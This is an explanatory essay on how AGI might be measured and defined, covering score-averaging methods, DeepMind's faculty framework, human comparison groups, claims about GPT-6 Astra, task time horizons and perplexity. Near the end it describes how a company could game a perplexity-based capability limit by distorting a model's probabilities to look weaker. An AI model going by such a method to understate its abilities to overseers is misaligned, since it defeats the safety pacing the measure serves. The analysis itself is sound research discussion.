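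For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use matrix puzzles they have kept private. A system gets 1% in each format for doing better than half of people and 2% for reaching the top tenth. The card-sorting test uses cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The person or system must work out the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", then notice when the rule changes without warning.

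The framework links deduction and induction each to a narrow CHC ability, but it names none for theory of mind, planning or adaptation. Strategy draws on theory of mind and planning, so it has weaker support as a required trait from the psychology of human testing than reasoning does. Theory of mind and planning together make up 3% of the total score.

Tests of fluid reasoning predict how well people do on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not be true of AI systems, so they give reasoning the same 10% weight as every other ability. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

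GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on tests given in a new session, after the system has had further experiences. The system may have to name the hobby of an invented character it read about 48 hours earlier, or follow a user's preference for a certain style of email. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools, such as internet search, for these tests. A system that saves notes to a file might therefore score close to zero or close to full marks, depending on whether the tester counts the file as a tool.

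In August 2026 the project's website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models existed. Newer models would probably do better in several areas. For example, the framework relates adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between moves.

### What an average assumes

Adding up ten component scores assumes that strengths can offset weaknesses. A system that gains five points in mathematics and loses five in memory keeps the same total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each component along with the total.

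Using the *geometric mean* instead assumes that high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a zero in one component. For ten components, it is the tenth root of the product of the scores, each expressed as a share of its maximum, so a single zero makes the result zero. The two kinds of average can differ widely, as GPT-5's results show.

| Long-term memory storage, as a share of its maximum | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
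|---|---|---|
| 0% (the actual result) | 57% | 0% |
| 1% | 57.1% | 39% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% |

The ordinary mean hardly changes when the system goes from no long-term memory to a little, which seems wrong for an ability that so much else depends on. But the geometric mean changes too much. It rises more when the memory score goes from 0% to 1% than when it goes from 1% to 100%, so marking one small memory question leniently would raise GPT-5's combined score more than perfecting its memory afterward.

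The choice of mean matters less for people, because someone who scores 60% on one ability is likely to score similarly on another, a pattern called the positive manifold. For scores of 60% and 50%, the ordinary mean is 55% and the geometric mean is 54.8%. Psychologists could therefore use simple totals without worrying much about how scores were combined, but the method can determine the result for a machine with an uneven profile.

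### A coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and proposes a compromise between these averages. It uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores and n is the number of components. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more, and lower values of p penalize them more again. For example, one system might score 90% and 10% on two abilities while another scores 50% on both.

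| p | Scores of 90% and 10% | Scores of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 30% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 22.5% | 50% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18% | 50% |

Fourati's measure is the average of this mean over all values of p from −1 to 1. The balanced system keeps its 50%, while the uneven one gets about 31.5%. For the profiles that Hendrycks and colleagues published, the results are 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (Fourati's version of GPT-5's ordinary mean is 58%, one point above the published total.)

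Averaging over many values avoids having to choose one, but the range from −1 to 1 still has to be chosen. The treatment of zeros also affects the result. Fourati replaces them with 0.000001, which is why the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% when the true figure is 0. With the same ten component scores, a constant a thousand times smaller would cut that 16% to about 8%, since the tenth root of 1,000 is roughly 2, and would also lower the overall 24%.

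Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with scores on hard benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, both closer to 24% than to 58%. But a benchmark's designers decide how difficult it is, so its percentages need not match a share of human ability. An easier set of puzzles would have supported the ordinary mean. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8% on the same benchmark, which doesn't by itself show that it has 95.8% of general intelligence.

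### Whether strengths should offset weaknesses

The case against letting high scores offset low ones is that abilities depend on one another. A system that can't remember anything from one day to the next, for example, will struggle to run a six-month project however good it is at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, a comparison that fits Fourati's measure better than their own total score.

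Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, and this gap was serious enough that he needed care for the rest of his life. But he did at least as well as most people on intelligence tests, and the psychologists who worked with him did not conclude that he had no general intelligence, although a geometric mean of zero would suggest this.

The strict rule looks even worse when a sense is impaired. A person deaf from birth could get full marks on nine components and zero for auditory processing. The ordinary mean would be 90% and the geometric mean would be 0, which is absurd as a measure of intelligence. A defender of the strict rule could plausibly reply that memory is essential to intelligence and hearing isn't. But somebody would then have to decide which of the ten components are essential, because neither CHC theory nor the mathematics of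 averages determines this.

The strict rule also depends heavily on how finely someone divides the abilities. Jolakoski and colleagues treat long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability in their list of CHC theory's broad abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined them, with a weight of 20%, GPT-5 would have earned 4 of those 20 points and had no zero. Its ordinary mean would still be 57%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 49%. Dividing the abilities further has the opposite effect. Fourati finds that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% under a weighted geometric mean of its five parts, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. If testers keep dividing abilities, almost anyone will eventually score zero on one of them.

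People and machines also find ways around their weaknesses. A forgetful person keeps a diary, and a model can reread a long record of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. They argue that rereading a long record is slow and expensive, and that it fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Researchers can test this claim by giving a system a task that lasts for weeks. If it does as well as a person with an ordinary memory, there's little reason to lower its score for how it remembers.

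The right rule for combining scores therefore depends on how the system will be used. Someone who uses it to translate individual letters loses almost nothing if it forgets each one afterwards, so its strengths can reasonably offset that weakness. A firm that wants a system to take over an employee's job should worry much more about its lowest scores, because one missing ability may make the work impossible.

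## What would count as reaching AGI

Test scores measure how able a system is, but deciding whether it is able enough to be an AGI requires a threshold. Most proposed thresholds compare the system with people. Two definitions can list the same abilities and still classify the same system differently, because one compares it with a typical adult and the other with experts.

### The ten faculties in DeepMind's framework

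Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed plan for this comparison in March 2026. Their framework has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which draw on several basic faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text | Recognising a voice on the phone |
| Generation | Producing speech, text and actions | Typing a clear reply |
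| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Following one speaker in a noisy room |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Picking up a new card game |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Recalling last week's meeting |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Working out who must have had the key |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Noticing a mistake in one's own sum |
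| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits, switching tasks | Taking a new route when the road is shut |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular area | Completing an unfamiliar puzzle |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting people and responding well | Negotiating a price |

Problem solving relies heavily on planning and reasoning, so a system that plans badly will probably do badly on two faculties. This would distort a total score, but Burnell and colleagues don't add the faculty scores together.

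One proposal for measuring progress toward AGI has three steps. Testers give the system many private tasks for each cognitive faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and then calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. Each task should target one ability, and the set should range from easy to very hard for people. The set should also mix formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

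The resulting profile leaves out speed and a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks, though both matter in practice. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed separately, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

### What it means to beat the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles but don't say which would make a system an AGI. A system below the median person on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

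Beating the median on all ten faculties is much harder than being as capable as a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would do it. People's abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, it would be 1 in 11.

The figure of 1 in 11 comes from a model in which each person has eleven random numbers. Their score on each of ten faculties is a different one of the first ten numbers minus the eleventh. The scores correlate at 0.5 because they share the eleventh number, and the median score is zero. Someone scores above the median on all ten faculties only if their eleventh number is the smallest, which happens one time in eleven.

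So if an AGI had to beat the median on every faculty, about nine people in ten would fail the same test. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system would match at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. In the same model, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would match only about 9% of people on all ten at once.

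A 99th-percentile threshold avoids this problem. At most 1% of people exceed it on each faculty, so at most 10% exceed it on any of the ten, and the system matches or outperforms at least 90% of people on all ten. The threshold is harder to measure, though, because in a sample of 100 people it depends on the scores of one or two.

### What the public contest produced

Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks cover metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition poorly. Google DeepMind therefore ran a contest with Kaggle for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. The prizes totalled $200,000, with two of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entries closed on 16 April 2026.

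*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, explains how Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won a prize for executive functions. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the target changes partway through. One Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then "I must finish what I started", and kept building.

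In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking the bad ones, and by then the rules were about to reverse. All five people who tried the battle games found them easy. But zxsimon doubts that the scores predict performance on real work, because the games don't closely resemble any job and the designers didn't show that the results hold under different prompts.

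Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, describes another entry, which tests planning by asking models to assign employees to shifts. A conventional program calculates the best schedule, and the model's schedule gets a score from 0 to 100 based on how it compares. The schedules have between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill.

| Model | Small schedules | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
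| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 came second of these four on medium schedules and last on large ones. A single percentile for planning would therefore depend on how many large problems the testers included. Neither Lothian's test nor Turn Bench has results from a representative sample of adults, so testers can't yet calculate a percentile from either.

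nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that a grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats a complaint from commenters on the forum Hacker News that AI had written another winning entry. The article is an opinion piece promoting other software, and it offers no evidence beyond the comments, so the complaint may be wrong.

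zxsimon suggests testing a model's uncertainty by offering it a bet instead of asking how confident it is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that answers is acting as if it is at least that confident. This assumes that the model is trying to maximise its points.

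Burnell and colleagues also warn that a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a DeepMind benchmark in November 2026 that addresses this problem with 544 prompts. It tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time has only about a 67% chance of answering it correctly 20 times in a row. Few people would fail so often at a question they found easy, so asking each question only once may overstate how closely a model matches human performance.

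### Choosing the people to compare with

Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the United States), because real-world tasks often require abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through schooling. Other definitions use different groups.

| Threshold | Comparison group | Level required | Range |
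|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind profile, lower version | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Above the median | All ten faculties |
| DeepMind profile, higher version | The same | 99th percentile | All ten faculties |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Equal breadth and strength | All ten components |
| "Competent AGI", in *Levels of AGI* | Adults who have the skill | At least the median | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
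| OpenAI's charter | People at work | Better than people | Most economically valuable work |

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind framework, rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches the median of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue as virtuoso but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI.

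The word "skilled" makes a large difference. Most adults in Britain can't read Japanese, so a system that recognised a few characters would read it better than the median British adult. Morris and colleagues would compare that system only with people who can read Japanese.

The effect also appears with ordinary skills. Suppose a system scores 60 on a report-writing test, and scores in each group follow a bell curve.

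| Comparison group | Average | Standard deviation | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 10 | 84th |
| Adults who finished upper secondary school | 53 | 9 | 78th |
| University graduates | 58 | 8 | 60th |
| People who write reports for a living | 70 | 6 | 5th |

The system easily beats the median adult but does worse than about 95% of professionals. The comparison with ordinary adults is relevant to whether it could help an ordinary person write a report, while a firm thinking of replacing its report writers needs the comparison with professionals.

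"A well-educated adult" is harder to use as a threshold than any of these groups, because well-educated adults vary in how good they are at each skill. A history graduate may have forgotten calculus, and an engineer may never have written a long essay. *A Definition of AGI* avoids this problem by setting a standard for each test, so in practice its threshold is the list of standards.

### Most economically valuable work

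OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition doesn't require deciding which mental abilities matter, since an employer can judge the work without a theory of reasoning. But people can measure "most" in several ways.

In a hypothetical economy of ten workers, four work at computers and earn £60,000 each, and six do manual jobs and earn £30,000 each. An AI system outperforms all four computer workers and none of the manual workers.

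| How "most" is measured | Share of work | Is the system an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 40% | No |
| Total pay | 57% | Yes |
| Work at a computer only | 100% | Yes |

Jobs also consist of many tasks. A system might do 90% of the tasks in every job better than people and still be unable to do any job alone. It would meet the charter's definition only if the definition refers to tasks rather than whole jobs.

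What the definition covers can also change as machines improve. Offices stopped paying people to do long calculations by hand once computers made the work almost free. If a new system did the same to translation, translation would no longer be valuable work and might stop counting towards the total. Aguilera Briones cites a version that avoids this by fixing the jobs in advance. Under that version, a system must be able to do more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers have adopted it.

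Wording affects forecasts too. Aguilera Briones reports that experts' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, but they gave full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116. A machine that can do every task in a job should be able to do the job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the experts understood the questions. The forecasts also predate the models of 2026.

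### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed.

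Astra's benchmark results are very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. These percentages can't be compared directly because some benchmarks are harder than others, and most of the benchmarks don't show how Astra compares with any group of people.

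Many of the older tests have never been applied to Astra. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace test, a system must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so a language model can't attempt it without a robot.

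Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to convert proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Astra did this with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model had found the solution, and the AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems achieved together.

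People who did have a definition in mind reached different conclusions. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived with language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things nobody had trained them to do. He treats generality and skill as separate, so a system can be general without being very good. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. Ben Goertzel says Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster.

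Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also concludes that AGI has been reached, under a four-stage definition. A system at the first stage works within a specific domain under close supervision. That is a useful description of a product, but it omits the generality that AGI is named for.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Above the median, or at the 99th percentile, on all ten DeepMind faculties | Unknown, because there is no full profile with a human baseline |
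| *A Definition of AGI* | Not shown, since the latest published total is 57%, for GPT-5 |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least emerging; competent is plausible but unproven |
| OpenAI's charter | No if physical work counts in full; not shown if only computer work does |
| ARC Prize: learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not shown, since the games cover only one kind of skill |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown, without evidence of success on eight |
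| Turing test | Only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of abilities | Yes, and so were the models of 2023 |
| Bach: learning better from much less text | No |
| Forrester | Yes, at the first of four stages |

Most of the undecided verdicts are undecided for lack of tests, some of which would be easy to run. For example, researchers could give Astra's successors and a few thousand adults the same tasks for each faculty. Other disagreements would remain whatever the tests found. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still reach different verdicts, because Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of what a system can do and Bach cares about how much it needs in order to learn.

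Brockman's view is easiest to defend under a definition like Agüera y Arcas's, but that definition doesn't explain why the AGI era should begin in September 2026 rather than three years earlier. A date that recent requires a threshold that Astra crossed and GPT-5 didn't. The clearest candidate is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh replies that the benchmark's games measure a very specific part of AGI. He thinks there will probably never be a single test for something general.

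### The length of tasks

Some yardsticks aren't based on reasoning, planning or any other trait. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a system can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

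They estimate it by fitting a curve like the one in item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here d is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings short of the horizon, so d is 2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. On a four-hour task, d is −2 and the model succeeds about 23% of the time. Someone who needed an 80% success rate could use it only for tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

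In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The strongest models now often complete day-long tasks.

The measure is easy to understand and has no maximum score, so models can't reach the top of the scale as they have on many benchmarks. But human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty. A person might need a day to add up ten thousand numbers, which a spreadsheet does instantly. The choice of people also matters. METR found that outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to fix problems in a program as the people who maintained it. The same model could therefore have a horizon of one hour based on the maintainers' times and many hours based on the contractors'.

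No particular task length marks the arrival of AGI. Almost everyone would accept a system as AGI if it could do any year-long task a person can do, but mainly because of the range of tasks rather than their length. A year-long horizon in software alone would not show whether the system could look after a garden or run a school.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Testers show the model a passage it hasn't seen, one word or part of a word at a time, and record the probability it gave to each word that came next. The perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice between four equally likely words.

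According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as companies showed that their safeguards were adequate. Brockman and Altman suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

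There is a good argument for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Predicting the last line of a detective story, where the inspector names the murderer, requires following the plot. Agüera y Arcas similarly argues that predicting text forces a model to learn a great deal about the world. Measuring perplexity also requires no theory of which abilities matter and no panel of judges.

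In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures, which measure how well a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so such a limit would leave companies free to use more of it.

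A company could easily game the measure. Under a limit, it would want its model to seem worse at prediction than it is, so it could halve every probability the model gives to real words and assign the rest to strings of letters that never occur. In the example, this would double the perplexity from 4 to 8, but the model would still rank real words in the same order and be just as useful.

Perplexity also can't mark the point at which AI matches people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found that even fairly small models beat people at this task. By this standard, AI passed human level years ago, when it still failed at simple arithmetic. Anyone setting a limit based on perplexity would need other evidence to decide which perplexity corresponds to which level of general ability.

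### Whether researchers should drop the term

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term is harmful as well as vague. A research goal should help people choose between projects, and they argue that AGI can't do this because researchers disagree about what it is and the shared word hides their disagreement. Two teams may both say they are working towards AGI when one wants to automate office jobs and the other wants to understand how children learn.

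Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that calling a system "general" lets developers put off decisions, which they call "generality debt". A team that builds a tool for reading X-rays has to decide which patients it is for and which mistakes matter most, but developers of a "general" system can leave those questions to somebody else. They would like researchers to state specific goals, pursue several at once, and involve more people in choosing them.

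One reply is that the direction towards AGI can be clear even if its boundary is vague. Nobody can say exactly where the north of England begins, but a driver leaving London for Newcastle knows which way to go. Goertzel similarly calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to something greater.

The reply works when a new system is better than the old one at some things and worse at none, because the new system is then closer to AGI whichever abilities matter most. It doesn't help when researchers have to choose which ability to improve, because people disagree about which choice would bring a system closer to AGI. Suppose a company has the budget either to train its model on a million more puzzles or to give it a lasting memory. Someone who counts the tasks a system can do may prefer the puzzles. Chollet would count the puzzles as extra experience, and Hendrycks and colleagues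 would probably prefer the memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are therefore right that the word can't settle such choices, and a team that names the memory problem as its goal has said something more useful. The term is still useful, though, because people need a name for a possible system that could do nearly everything a person can, if only to discuss what would happen to jobs. A rough idea is enough for that discussion, but a contract or law that takes effect when a company reaches AGI would need an exact definition that a court could apply.

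### Judging a claim by its own definition

Aguilera Briones designed a procedure for deciding whether AGI has arrived, without adding another definition of it. Anyone who claims that it has arrived has to state which definition they are using, and the procedure rates that definition as low, partial or high on five questions. These are the ratings for a loose claim that AI outperforms people at cognitive tasks, and for the definition in OpenAI's charter.

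| Question | "Outperforms people at cognitive tasks" | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Could competent people agree on whether a system passes? | Partial | Partial |
| Does it require breadth, with the areas fixed in advance? | Low | Partial |
| Does it state whether the system must act on its own? | Low | Partial |
| Does it specify the standard or comparison group? | Low | Partial |
| Will the same rule mean the same thing later? | Unstable | Partial |

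The charter's "partial" rating on autonomy looks too harsh. Aguilera Briones says the charter leaves its position unstated, but its definition begins with the words "highly autonomous systems". The charter still doesn't say how autonomous a system must be, so "partial" may be right for that reason instead.

The procedure also records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones says that having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. Brockman's company sells Astra and Huang's sells the chips that run such models, which is a reason to want an independent test of their claims.

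Aguilera Briones tested the procedure on the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeded only under the loose definition in the table. It failed under *Levels of AGI*, *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's approach, and could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence about jobs. The claim is persuasive because it combines "a well-educated adult" from a demanding definition with "many tasks" from an easy one.

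Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and rated them alone, so nobody yet knows whether others would give the same ratings. The five questions also test whether a definition is precise, not whether its threshold is sensible. For example, someone could define AGI as a system that, without help, beats the weakest 1% of adults on each of DeepMind's ten faculties, using tests fixed in 2026. That definition should do well on all five questions, but hardly anyone would accept it.

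The procedure is still better than arguing about whether AGI has arrived without defining it. Brockman could have said, for example, that Astra outperforms the median adult with an upper secondary education on all ten faculties when it keeps its reasoning between steps. Others could then have tested that claim, and those who wanted a higher threshold could have specified it.
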